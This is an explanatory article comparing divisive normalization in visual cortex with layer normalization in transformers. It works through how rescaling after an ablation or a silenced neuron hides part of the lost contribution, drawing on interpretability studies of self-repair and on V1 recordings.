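# Divisive Normalization in Cortex and Layer Normalization in Transformers: How Far Rescaling Hides a Silenced Part

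## Silencing a part while the rest is rescaled

Neuroscientists have described divisive normalization across the sensory systems and in several other parts of the brain. A neuron responds as if the circuit had divided its driving input by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of neurons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a comparable step that divides a vector of internal activity by a measure of the vector's size. Researchers in both fields learn what a part does by switching it off and recording the loss, but division can make that loss smaller than the part's contribution. The silenced part was adding to the divisor as well as to the output, so removing it usually shrinks the divisor and makes the remaining output larger.

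In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) overwrote the output of one unit in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, including on words where that unit had been raising the score of the correct continuation. The score fell by less than the unit had contributed, and when they overwrote the output with zeros, it even rose on some words. No other unit sits downstream of that one to react to its loss, so only the divisor could have changed. It had shrunk, which scaled up the rest of the network's contribution to the correct word's score.

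### Neurons, heads and a running sum

A neuron signals with electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Silencing a neuron means holding that rate at or near zero. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, for example, the experimenters inactivated cortex with a laser on some trials and compared each cell's firing with its firing on trials without the laser, using the 150-millisecond window when the cell normally responded most strongly to a visual stimulus. The normalization model predicts side effects from such an experiment. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes the model as one in which the collective activity of a neuron's neighbours scales its response.

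A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure as a running sum, in which every head and every MLP adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream. The heads within a layer do so independently of one another. A component is anything that adds to this sum. At the end, the model divides the stream by its size (using LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a last step turns the logits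 into probabilities.

### What goes in the place of the missing part

Ablation is the transformer's version of silencing, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) itself points out the parallel with neuroscience. Later layers need a vector where the component's output would be, so ablation replaces that output with another vector. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input.

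The measured effect of silencing a part depends heavily on the value that replaces its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information that distorts what later layers compute. To estimate the second kind, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the loss under this constant was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. Most of the loss measured by these three methods on this task therefore came from the replacement values rather than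 the missing information.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place zero, mean and resample ablation on a single axis. In their experiments, a model judges statements true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer. A dose of +1 leaves a component's signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces it with the partner's signal. The data, not the experimenter, determine the dose each of the three methods gives.

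The choice of replacement also affects the divisor, because a mean or resampled vector generally has some length, unlike a vector of zeros. Rushing and Nanda compared the divisor before and after ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

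### Measuring the loss

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream can define the remaining terms. The first number counts towards Mary, the correct next token, and the second towards John. The model divides both numbers by the stream's Euclidean length, then multiplies by ten to get the logits. On the intact run, the stream is (8, 6) and its length is 10, so the logits are 8 for Mary and 6 for John. One attention head wrote 4.5 of the 8 in the stream.

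The head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a logit when every other component and the divisor are held fixed, which here is 10 × 4.5 / 10 = 4.5 logits. When an experimenter zero-ablates the head, the change in the stream causes a later component to raise its output for Mary by 1. The stream becomes (4.5, 6), its length falls to 7.5, and Mary's logit becomes 10 × 4.5 / 7.5 = 6.

| | Intact | Head removed, divisor held at 10 | Head removed, divisor free |
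|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Logit for Mary | 8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Logit for John | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mary minus John | 2 | −1.5 | −2 |

The total effect of the ablation is the change in the logit after everything downstream has responded, here a loss of 2. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that other changes in the network restore, here 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 logits. In a real model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a component usually reduced the logit by less than the component's direct effect. They had expected it to reduce the logit by more, because removing a component should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

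The rescaling factor is the divisor before removal over the divisor after it, 10 / 7.5, or about 1.33. Repeating the ablation with the divisor fixed at its original value, a frozen-scale comparison, isolates the effect of rescaling. In this comparison, shown in the middle column, Mary loses 3.5 logits. Of the 2.5 logits of self-repair, 1 therefore came from the later component and 1.5 from the smaller divisor. The hidden fraction is the share of the frozen-scale loss that disappears when the divisor can change, which is 1.5 / 3.5, or 43%.

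### The common-factor rule

Mary's logit recovered a good part of its loss, but the toy model now gives John a higher logit. This follows from a rule that holds for any system that divides all its surviving parts by the same number. Let the surviving parts have values x₁, x₂ and so on before the division, let the divisor change from S to S′, both positive, and let g = S / S′ be the rescaling factor.

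Before the change yᵢ = xᵢ / S, and after it yᵢ′ = xᵢ / S′ = g yᵢ, with g > 0.

Therefore yᵢ′ / yⱼ′ = yᵢ / yⱼ (for yⱼ ≠ 0), yᵢ′ keeps the sign of yᵢ, and yᵢ′ > yⱼ′ exactly when yᵢ > yⱼ.

Rescaling can restore the total activity of a group of neurons after one is silenced, but not the pattern of activity across them. Suppose four neurons fire at 30, 10, 10 and 10 spikes per second, and the first neuron's higher rate signals a vertical edge. If the first is silenced and the others double their rates, the four fire at 0, 20, 20 and 20. The total is still 60, so measuring overall activity would reveal no loss, even though the signal for the vertical edge is gone.

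In the table, removing the head leaves Mary's and John's logits in a ratio of 3 to 4, whether or not the divisor changes. John leads by 1.5 with the divisor frozen and by 2 when it is free to shrink. The hidden fraction therefore depends on the measure. It is 43% for Mary's logit but about −14% for the difference between the two logits, where rescaling makes the damage look worse by raising the loss from 3.5 to 4.

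The rule applies to a language model's final logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, called temperature scaling, preserves the ranking of the outputs, and *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) relies on this fact. The scaling does change confidence, since a multiplier above one puts more of the probability on the leading token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified final-layer neurons that write mostly into directions the output matrix maps to almost zero. These neurons have little direct effect on any logit, but they alter the size of the residual stream and hence the LayerNorm scale. Ablating them changes the model's confidence with minimal effect on its prediction.

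*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this effect in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the three strongest such neurons lowered the entropy of the output, a measure of its uncertainty, by over 3%, but changed the prediction loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither, which is good evidence that the neurons had been acting through the divisor.

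The rule holds only if all the survivors share one divisor and their values before the division stay the same. The first condition may not hold in cortex, where different neurons may draw on different pools. The rule also applies only at the point of division. A constant the network adds afterwards does not scale with the rest, and a later nonlinear stage can turn a uniform change in its input into an uneven change in its output.

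### Rescaling, backup and plasticity

This kind of compensation is instantaneous in the sense that it arises from the running computation, without changing any synapse or weight. In a transformer, it happens within a single forward pass, and restoring the silenced part's original output restores the original logits. In cortex, "instantaneous" applies more loosely because a circuit needs some time to update its divisor, but its connections can stay the same.

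Backup is as immediate as rescaling, so the two are easy to confuse. A backup component changes its own output when another component fails, as the later component in the toy model did. McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and saw a later one increase its contribution to the same token, which they named the Hydra effect. A backup can repair a pattern because it can add to one token's score without changing the others.

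In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate when other heads are removed. The model has three attention heads that promote the correct name in Mary-and-John sentences, and eight that researchers had already identified as backups. Removing the three lowered the margin between the correct and the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then replayed the ablated runs with the normalization denominators fixed at their original values. The eight heads kept about 80% of the growth in their measured importance, so changes in the denominators cannot explain most of that growth.

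Ahmad and colleagues question whether "backup" is the right word. They argue that many apparent backups were opposing the ablated component all along and oppose it less once its signal fades. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested across four models, 52 behaved this way, with a response that changed in proportion to the dose. On either account, the apparent backup's own output has changed, and a frozen-scale comparison still counts that change.

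In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of repair by writing the harm at the output as H = D − R − B − N. D is the direct contribution removed, R is the relief from heads that had been suppressing the answer, B is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of the final normalization. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair totaled 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from B, 0.32 from R and about 0.14 from N. But their method fixes only the final divisor. LayerNorm also acts inside the earlier layers, and any rescaling there changes the input to later components, so its effect is counted in R or B. Gong and colleagues avoided this by fixing the denominators throughout the replayed run, so the two methods may give different estimates of how much rescaling contributes.

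Plasticity is slower and changes the system itself, through stronger or weaker synapses in a brain or further training in a network. If an animal recovers in the weeks after a lesion, the cause may be plasticity, rescaling or a backup, and its behaviour alone will not show which. Silencing cortex with light on only some trials gives synapses much less time to adjust, and freezing a transformer's weights rules plasticity out.

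## Divisive normalization and what it predicts when a neuron is silenced

How much of a loss a cortical circuit can hide within a single trial depends on what goes into its divisor. The equation neuroscientists use for this division comes from work on primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Heeger (1992) proposed it in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* to explain responses that the older, linear account of V1 neurons could not.

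### Where the linear account failed

A V1 neuron responds to light in one small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and most V1 neurons respond best to edges or stripes at one orientation. Experimenters usually test them with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. They adjust a grating's strength by changing its contrast, the difference in brightness between the stripes. In the linear account, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the light across its receptive field, with positive weights in some places and negative in others. A vertical grating drives the neuron strongly if the light stripes fall on the positive weights and the dark stripes on the negative ones.

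This account makes two wrong predictions. It predicts that doubling the contrast of a grating doubles the response, but real responses level off at high contrast. It also predicts that adding a second grating that evokes no response of its own changes nothing. But Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon report in *Computational models of cortical visual processing* that laying a perpendicular grating over the preferred one typically cuts the neuron's response to about half. To fix these problems, Heeger kept the weighted sum and added a division after it.

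### The equation

In its now-standard form, the response of neuron j is

Rⱼ = γ xⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ wⱼₖ xₖⁿ)

- Rⱼ is the neuron's response, usually its firing rate.
- xⱼ is its drive, the weighted sum from the linear account, with negative values set to zero because a firing rate cannot be negative.
- n is an exponent that exaggerates differences between strong and weak drives.
- γ is the gain, which sets the highest response the neuron can reach.
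- σ is the semi-saturation constant. It prevents division by zero and sets how strong the drive must be before the division matters much.
- wⱼₖ is the weight of neuron k in neuron j's normalization pool.

For a single grating, the drive and the pool both grow with contrast c, and the equation reduces to a multiple of cⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ). With n = 2 and σ at 20% contrast, the response reaches 20% of its maximum at 10% contrast, 50% at 20%, 80% at 40% and 94% at 80%. The response more than doubles between 10% and 20% contrast, then levels off at high contrast.

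*Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators* (Heeger, 1993) used n = 2 and gave every neuron in a pool the same weight, so a neuron with twice the drive of its neighbour adds four times as much to the pool. Later fits to V1 neurons mostly gave values of n between 1.0 and 3.5, with an average of about 2. In Heeger's model, the sum includes neuron j itself, so each neuron also suppresses its own response. Heeger simulated 240 cells, and those that differed only in preferred orientation shared one divisor. Cells tuned to finer or coarser stripes had different divisors, so even this early version did not use a single divisor for all of V1.

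The shared divisor also preserves the ratios between neurons' responses when contrast changes. Heeger starts from the common view that these ratios represent a stimulus's orientation, whatever its contrast. But neurons have a limited range of firing rates, which makes the ratios hard to preserve. Suppose two neurons have drives of 3 and 1 at low contrast and 300 and 100 at high contrast, with n = 1 and σ = 10. If each divided only by its own drive plus σ, the ratio of their responses would fall from about 2.5 at low contrast to 1.1 at high contrast. With a shared divisor, the ratio stays at 3. Contrast can't distort the pattern of responses because the divisor scales them all by a common factor, which is also why rescaling can't repair a damaged pattern. As *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* points out, the shared divisor also makes the neurons compete.

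### Evidence from intact cortex

Saturation in V1 depends on contrast. A grating at a poor orientation evokes far fewer spikes than one at the preferred orientation, yet the two response curves level off at similar contrasts. If saturation arose inside each neuron, it would set in at a particular firing rate, so something other than the neuron's own firing must cause it. A pool of neurons with many different preferred orientations would have this effect. The recordings that Heeger compared with the model show a similar pattern for motion, with the ratio between a neuron's responses to its two directions of motion staying roughly constant as contrast rises.

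The same pool explains cross-orientation suppression, the drop in response when a perpendicular grating is added. The added grating does not drive the recorded neuron, but it drives others that contribute to the divisor. If each grating alone adds P to the pool, the divisor rises from σⁿ + P to σⁿ + 2P while the neuron's drive stays the same. When P is much larger than σⁿ, this nearly halves the response, which is close to the typical reduction in the recordings.

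Some data fit the equation less well. In macaque V1, *Stimulus-induced dissociation of neuronal firing rates and local field potential gamma power* reports that a perpendicular grating significantly reduced firing at 32% contrast but not at 16% or 64%. The equation predicts only a weak effect at low contrast, which is consistent with the result at 16%. The result at 64% is harder to explain because suppression should grow with contrast, although a non-significant result does not rule out suppression.

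When both stimuli drive the neuron, the larger divisor makes the response closer to an average than a sum. With n = 1 and equal contrasts, the two drives add in the numerator while the pool doubles, so at high contrast the response to the pair approaches the mean of the two separate responses. If one stimulus is much stronger, it dominates, particularly when n is above one. At n = 2, a grating with three times the contrast of another contributes nine times as much to the pool. Experiments have found both outcomes. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites several monkey studies in which a weighted average fitted the responses to multiple stimuli, and one in which the stronger stimulus alone often determined the response. The latter study examined regions that respond selectively to particular categories of object, and the normalization model predicted its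 result too.

Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, measured how far individual neurons depart from addition. They showed awake mice two perpendicular gratings, separately and together as a plaid, each at 50% contrast. Their index takes the sum of the two separate responses, subtracts the response to the plaid, and divides by the total of all three responses. It is 0 if the neuron adds the two responses and 0.33 if it averages them. The median was 0.15 in 341 neurons recorded by imaging calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, and 0.13 in 63 units recorded with electrodes. The median response to the plaid was therefore about 74% of the sum with imaging and 77% with electrodes, whereas averaging would have given 50%.

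The neurons also varied widely. The middle half of the imaged neurons had indices from 0.03 to 0.25, and about a quarter of the electrode units had an index of −0.01 or lower, meaning that their combined response equaled or slightly exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. Zayyad and colleagues compare their electrode median with one of about 0.2 from macaque area MT, a region that responds to visual motion. Normalization does occur in mouse V1, but in the typical neuron it falls well short of the halving described in the classic accounts.

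The same equation can explain surround suppression, in which a V1 neuron's response grows as a grating fills its receptive field, then falls as the grating spreads into the area around it. This happens if the pool covers a wider area than the receptive field, so that a larger grating keeps adding to the divisor after it has stopped adding to the drive. Suppose σⁿ is 10 and a grating that just fills the receptive field contributes 30 to both the drive and the pool. The response is 30 / 40, or 75% of the maximum. If a larger grating adds 60 to the pool alone, the response drops to 30 / 100, or 30%. With a fainter stimulus that supplies a hundredth of these amounts, σⁿ makes up most of the divisor, and the same enlargement lowers the response by only about 5.5% relative to its earlier value.

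This fits the finding that neurons sum over a larger area at low contrast, which *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* lists among the model's successes. In the best account of those data, the receptive field and the normalization pool stay the same size, and contrast changes only their relative strength.

Heeger's 1993 paper also tests the model with a stimulus comparison that has no obvious connection to saturation. A stationary grating that flickers is mathematically the sum of two gratings of half the contrast, drifting in opposite directions. The pool in Heeger's model grows with the square of contrast, so a flickering grating of contrast c contributes (c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2 to the pool, half as much as a single drifting grating of the same contrast. If a neuron were linear, an experimenter could calculate its responses to drifting gratings from its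 responses to flickering ones. In Heeger's model, this calculation overestimates the response to the non-preferred direction, partly because the drifting grating causes more suppression. Earlier recordings had shown this error, and the simulation reproduced it qualitatively without fitting parameters to the data.

### Pools that favour similar neurons

These tests don't show which neurons belong to a pool or how much weight each one has. Many versions of the model assume equal weights across all orientations. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights from recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed natural images and textures for 60 milliseconds each. Their model passes each image through 32 filters, divides each filter's output by a weighted sum of all the outputs, and combines the results to predict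 each neuron's spike count.

In the fitted pools, filters oriented within 45 degrees of the filter being normalized contributed 1.5 times as much to its divisor as filters further away in orientation. In a finer comparison, the filters closest in orientation contributed 2.3 times as much as the perpendicular ones. The average exponent was 1.61, in line with earlier fits.

Burg and colleagues also compared four models by how much of the explainable variance, which excludes random variation between repeated presentations of an image, each captured.

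| Model | Explainable variance captured |
|---|---|
| Filters without normalization | 46.6% |
| Normalization with equal weights | 48.9% |
| Normalization with fitted weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer neural network | 52.3% |

Most of the improvement from normalization came from the division itself, and the uneven weights added a smaller but statistically significant amount. A pool with equal weights is therefore a reasonable first approximation. The neural network performed better than both versions of the equation, which suggests that V1 neurons also do something neither version captures. The weights describe filters inside a model, so they are indirect evidence about which real neurons suppress one another.

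Other studies also found that pools are uneven. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* found that a pool with equal weights for all orientations could not explain why one class of patterns, called snakes, evoked larger responses in human visual cortex. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* recorded across the layers of macaque V1 and found differences in how far suppression reaches, how selective it is for orientation, and when it arrives. These differences are evidence against treating all of V1 as a single pool.

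### Removing one neuron from an equal pool

With equal weights, the equation gives an exact prediction for the effect of silencing one neuron. Let d be that neuron's drive, D the total drive of the pool including d, and S the semi-saturation constant, with each drive and the constant already raised to the power n. The full divisor is then S + D. To keep the algebra short, all weights are 1 and responses are fractions of the gain γ.

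The summed response of the intact pool is D / (S + D), the expression that *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1* uses for the output of a whole population. Silencing the neuron gives:

With the divisor frozen: (D − d) / (S + D)

With the divisor free: (D − d) / (S + D − d)

The frozen-scale loss is d / (S + D), which is simply the silenced neuron's own response. When the divisor is free to shrink, each survivor's response grows by the rescaling factor (S + D) / (S + D − d). The amount recovered is the difference between the two lines above:

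d (D − d) / [(S + D)(S + D − d)]

Dividing this by the frozen-scale loss gives the hidden fraction:

(D − d) / (S + D − d)

The same formula gives the remaining neurons' summed response after the silencing, as a fraction of γ. The closer the remaining pool is to its ceiling, the more of the loss is hidden. As long as S is above zero, less than 100% of the loss is hidden, so the sum always falls a little.

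The table works through three pools with S = 10, each made up of neurons with equal drives.

| | Ten neurons, strong drive | Ten neurons, weak drive | A hundred neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total drive, D | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Drive removed, d | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Growth of each survivor | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Fall in summed response, divisor frozen | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Fall in summed response, divisor free | 1% | 9.2% | 0.09% |
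| Hidden fraction | 90% | 8.3% | 91% |

In the strongly driven pool of ten, silencing one neuron would reduce the total response by only 1%. With weak drive, the constant makes up most of the divisor, so silencing a neuron barely changes the divisor, and the total response falls by almost that neuron's full share. The same circuit could therefore hide most of a lesion's effect during a high-contrast stimulus but very little of it during a faint one.

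Each survivor's response grows by 0.9% in both the weakly driven pool and the pool of a hundred, but the hidden fractions are 8.3% and 91% because the pools have different numbers of survivors. Nine gains of 0.9% add up to about 8% of one neuron's response, and ninety-nine add up to about 91%. An experimenter who records only a few survivors therefore can't tell how much of the loss is hidden without knowing the size of the pool, and may not even detect the rescaling. A neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second would gain less than 0.2 spikes per second, which could easily be lost in trial-to-trial variation.

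Silencing more neurons makes the growth easier to detect. If an experimenter silences five of the ten strongly driven neurons, the responses of the other five grow by 83% and the total response falls by only 8.3%. The hidden fraction drops slightly, from 90% to 83%, because the remaining pool's total response is further from its ceiling.

### What plaids imply about the hidden fraction

The value of S = 10 is arbitrary, but the plaid experiments give a rough idea of how large S is in relation to D. Suppose each grating adds P to the pool and the neuron's drives add in the numerator. The response to the plaid, as a fraction of the summed responses to its gratings, is then

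r = (S + P) / (S + 2P)

The pool's share of the divisor during the plaid is 2P / (S + 2P), which equals 2(1 − r). When the silenced neuron is a small part of a large pool, the hidden fraction nearly equals this share.

In the mouse data of Zayyad and colleagues, the median neuron had an r of about 0.74 with imaging and 0.77 with electrodes, which would give hidden fractions of about 52% and 46%, respectively, during the plaid. With one grating alone, the pool's share of the divisor is smaller, so the estimates fall to about 35% and 30%. The macaque MT index of 0.2 implies a hidden fraction of about 67% for a plaid. By these estimates, rescaling in visual cortex could hide a substantial part of a small loss, but less than the 90% in the worked example.

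Even these estimates are probably too high for silencing in V1, because some of the suppression may arise before signals reach cortex, and silencing a cortical neuron would not change that part of the divisor. No single figure describes V1 either, since the same calculation gives values from about 12% to 80% across the middle half of the imaged mouse neurons.

### When the pool is uneven

Unequal weights give each survivor its own divisor. If the silenced neuron has weight wⱼ in neuron j's pool, and Dⱼ is the total weighted drive of that pool, then neuron j grows by

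(S + Dⱼ) / (S + Dⱼ − wⱼd)

A neuron with wⱼ = 0 does not change at all, and the survivors no longer keep their original ratios.

The ten strongly driven neurons can also be split into five that respond best to vertical edges and five that respond best to horizontal ones. Neurons in the same group get 2.3 times the weight of neurons in the other group, a ratio borrowed from Burg and colleagues, who found it between the most similar and the perpendicular filters. The weights are then scaled so that every Dⱼ is still 100. Silencing one vertical neuron raises the responses of the other vertical neurons by 14.5% and those of the horizontal neurons by 5.8%. The hidden fraction of the summed response is 87%, close to the 90% for equal weights, so a measurement of total activity would hardly distinguish unequal weights from equal ones.

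The pattern across the neurons does differ. Before the silencing, the vertical and horizontal groups had equal totals. With equal weights, the vertical total falls to 80% of the horizontal total. With the uneven weights, it falls only to 87%, because the neurons most like the missing one gain the most. If each group drew its pool only from its own members, the vertical total would recover to 98% of the horizontal, and the horizontal neurons would not change. Unlike a single shared divisor, an uneven pool can therefore repair part of a pattern. It restores the balance between the groups, but not whatever distinguished the silenced neuron from the others in its group.

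### When the pool draws on inputs

The derivation also assumes that silencing a neuron removes its contribution from the divisor. Whether it does depends on where the circuit gets the pooled signal. Iyer and Burge (2019), in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, note that models compute the normalization factor either from local properties of the stimulus or from the responses of other neurons in a local pool. The two methods can give identical results for an intact circuit, but silencing a neuron in the pool changes the divisor only if the factor is computed from neural responses.

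If the circuit pools the drives before they reach the neurons' outputs, blocking one neuron's spikes removes its response but leaves its drive in the divisor. The survivors do not change, and the hidden fraction is zero. Heeger's 1993 model works the other way round. The equation contains the drives, but the simulated circuit feeds the neurons' outputs back to suppress the whole group. If G is the sum of the outputs, each neuron settles at

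Rⱼ = (xⱼ² / σ²)(γ − G)

Adding up these responses and solving for G recovers the original equation. Silencing one output removes its term from G, and solving again gives a divisor of S + D − d, as in the derivation.

A real circuit may combine the two arrangements. If the silenced neuron's output supplies only half of its contribution to the divisor, then in the first pool in the table the survivors' responses grow by 4.8% instead of 10%, and the hidden fraction falls from 90% to 43%. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* calls normalization a computational-level description that various mechanisms could implement, so the equation alone cannot determine the proportions.

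The effect also depends on how the neuron is silenced. Removing its input instead of blocking its spikes takes its drive out of the divisor under either arrangement, so the other neurons' responses should increase. Comparing the two methods in the same circuit would in principle show where the pooled signal comes from.

These calculations hold the survivors' drives constant, but cortical neurons also excite one another, so silencing one may weaken the input to the rest. Suppose each survivor's drive, after being raised to the power n, falls by a tenth. In the strongly driven pool of ten, each survivor still responds about 9% more than it did originally, because the weaker drives also shrink the divisor. In the weakly driven pool, each survivor responds about 8% less.

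## How cortical circuits divide, and how quickly

The normalization equation does not specify which circuit performs the division. Neuroscientists have proposed several candidates, which differ in whether silencing one V1 neuron would change the divisor.

| Proposed mechanism | What the circuit pools | What does the dividing | Effect of silencing one V1 neuron on the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunting inhibition | Spikes of cortical neurons | Inhibitory synapses that make the membrane leakier | Shrinks |
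| Thalamic saturation | Light and dark stripes that overlap on each thalamic cell | The ceiling on each thalamic cell's response | None |
| Synaptic depression | Spikes arriving from the thalamus | Tired synapses between thalamus and cortex | None |
| Stabilized supralinear network | Spikes of cortical neurons | Inhibition that outgrows excitation | Usually shrinks, but survivors also lose excitation |
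| Reduced recurrent excitation, including ORGaNICs | Spikes of cortical neurons | A lower gain on the excitation cortical neurons give one another | Shrinks |

### Inhibition or the thalamus

The first proposal was shunting inhibition. A neuron's voltage is roughly its input current divided by its conductance, which measures how easily current leaks through the membrane. A shunting synapse opens extra leaks while adding little current. If active cortical neurons excite inhibitory interneurons, and these open leaks in the surrounding neurons, then each neuron's conductance is a resting value plus a term that grows with the pooled activity. The divisor in the normalization equation has the same form. Silencing one neuron would close some of the leaks and amplify the others' responses.

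Shunting inhibition divides a neuron's voltage but not its firing rate. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* (2026) reviews the evidence that shunting inhibition alone subtracts from firing rates. A firing neuron resets its voltage after every spike, so its average voltage stays near threshold however strong the drive is, and the shunt drains a nearly constant current. To divide the firing rate, a circuit has to change excitation and inhibition together, in balance.

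Two other explanations place the division before the cortical neurons. The thalamus relays signals from the eyes to V1, and Priebe and Ferster traced much of cross-orientation suppression to the limited response range of thalamic cells. For example, suppose a vertical grating drives each cell in a row of thalamic cells by 1 unit, and the row feeds a V1 neuron that prefers vertical edges. When a horizontal grating of equal contrast is added, the stripes reinforce each other at some cells and cancel at others. In an extreme case, half the cells receive 2 units and half receive none. If their responses were proportional to the input, the average would still be 1. If responses level off at 1.4, the average falls to 0.7, and a V1 neuron whose firing grows with the square of its input fires at 49% of its earlier rate. This is close to the halving in the classic recordings, and it requires no suppression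 between cortical neurons.

Freeman and colleagues proposed that synaptic depression adds to this effect. After a synapse releases transmitter, it briefly releases less, so extra thalamic spikes from the second grating weaken the synapses that carry signals from the first. In their recordings, a second grating still suppressed V1 neurons when it drifted too fast to evoke much response in cortex. This is hard to explain if the normalization pool consists of cortical spikes.

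With either thalamic mechanism, the hidden fraction for a silenced V1 neuron would be close to zero, apart from any effect through feedback from cortex to thalamus. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* cites recent experiments in which such a feedforward mechanism was enough to explain why V1 responses to two stimuli together are smaller than the sum of the responses to each alone. If that holds generally, the earlier estimates from the mouse plaid data are far too high for silencing within V1. Inhibition may still explain why neurons differ in normalization strength. In the paper's model, a neuron normalized more strongly when the inhibitory current it received normalized less, and its normalization was only weakly related to its excitatory currents.

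### Division by recurrent connections

In the stabilized supralinear network model, normalization arises from the connections among cortical neurons. "Supralinear" means that a neuron's output grows faster than its input, for example as the square of the input. At low activity, an extra input spike has little effect on a neuron, so neurons hardly influence one another. As activity rises, each neuron becomes much more sensitive to its neighbours. Excitation among them would then grow uncontrollably, but inhibition grows faster, so the neighbours' net influence becomes suppressive.

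A stripped-down version with two neurons keeps the squaring and the inhibition but leaves out the mutual excitation. Each neuron receives an input c and inhibition equal to the pair's total output:

r₁ = (c₁ − r₁ − r₂)², and likewise for r₂

When both inputs are 10, each neuron responds at 4. Silencing the second neuron lets the first rise to 7.3, so the total falls from 8 to 7.3 instead of to 4, and the hidden fraction is 82%. When both inputs are 0.1, the hidden fraction is only 15%. This pattern matches the normalization equation, although the circuit has no division step.

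The prediction is less clear once excitation is added back, because a surviving neuron that relied on the silenced neuron's excitation may respond less. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports mixed effects of this kind. Inactivating a local group of excitatory cells in monkey V1 affected neurons elsewhere in V1 in ways that ranged from full suppression to full facilitation.

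Sato, Haider and colleagues (2016) argue in *An excitatory basis for divisive normalization in visual cortex* that normalization withdraws excitation instead of adding inhibition. They used light to activate neurons in mouse visual cortex while recording from inside other cells, and found that synaptic excitation decreased during normalization. If normalization worked by shunting inhibition, inhibition should have increased. The result fits a circuit in which cortical neurons amplify one another's responses and the normalization pool reduces that amplification.

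### The ORGaNICs circuit, step by step

Oscillatory recurrent gated neural integrator circuits (ORGaNICs) express this idea in equations. In *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, Heeger and Zemlianova (2020) described an earlier recurrent circuit for V1. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* extends the approach to V1 and V2, the next visual area, with connections in both directions between them.

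Each area in the model has four types of cell. Principal cells carry the visual response. Excitatory modulator cells add up the principal cells' activity and so carry the pooled signal. One group of inhibitory modulator cells uses that signal to reduce the recurrent gain, the factor by which principal cells amplify activity within their area. A second inhibitory group tracks the principal cells and adjusts the effect of feedback from the higher area.

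The division is easiest to follow without feedback and with each principal cell amplifying only itself. Let z be a cell's input drive, v its voltage and R = v² its firing rate. Let m be the output of the excitatory modulators and a the activity of the inhibitory modulators that set the gain. With equal pool weights, the circuit settles when

v = z/2 + v / (1 + a)

a = m + am

m² = σ²/4 + m² ΣR

The first equation gives the cell half its input drive plus its own amplified activity, with a recurrent gain of 1 / (1 + a). The second equation makes that gain equal to 1 − m, so more pooled activity means less amplification. Putting 1 − m into the first equation gives v = z / (2m), and therefore R = z² / (4m²). The third equation then becomes 4m² = σ² + Σz², and the rate is

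R = z² / (σ² + Σz²)

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2. Each cell amplifies its own activity, and the circuit adjusts that amplification until the firing rates match the equation, without computing the quotient directly.

Setting σ² and each z² to 0.1 keeps the proportions of the strongly driven pool of ten from the previous section. With these values, the intact circuit settles at m = 0.524 and a recurrent gain of 0.476. The pool consists of the cells' outputs, as in Heeger's 1993 circuit, so blocking one principal cell's output removes its rate from ΣR. Then m falls to 0.5 and the gain rises to 0.5. Each remaining cell's rate rises from 0.091 to 0.1, the same 10% increase that the equation gave.

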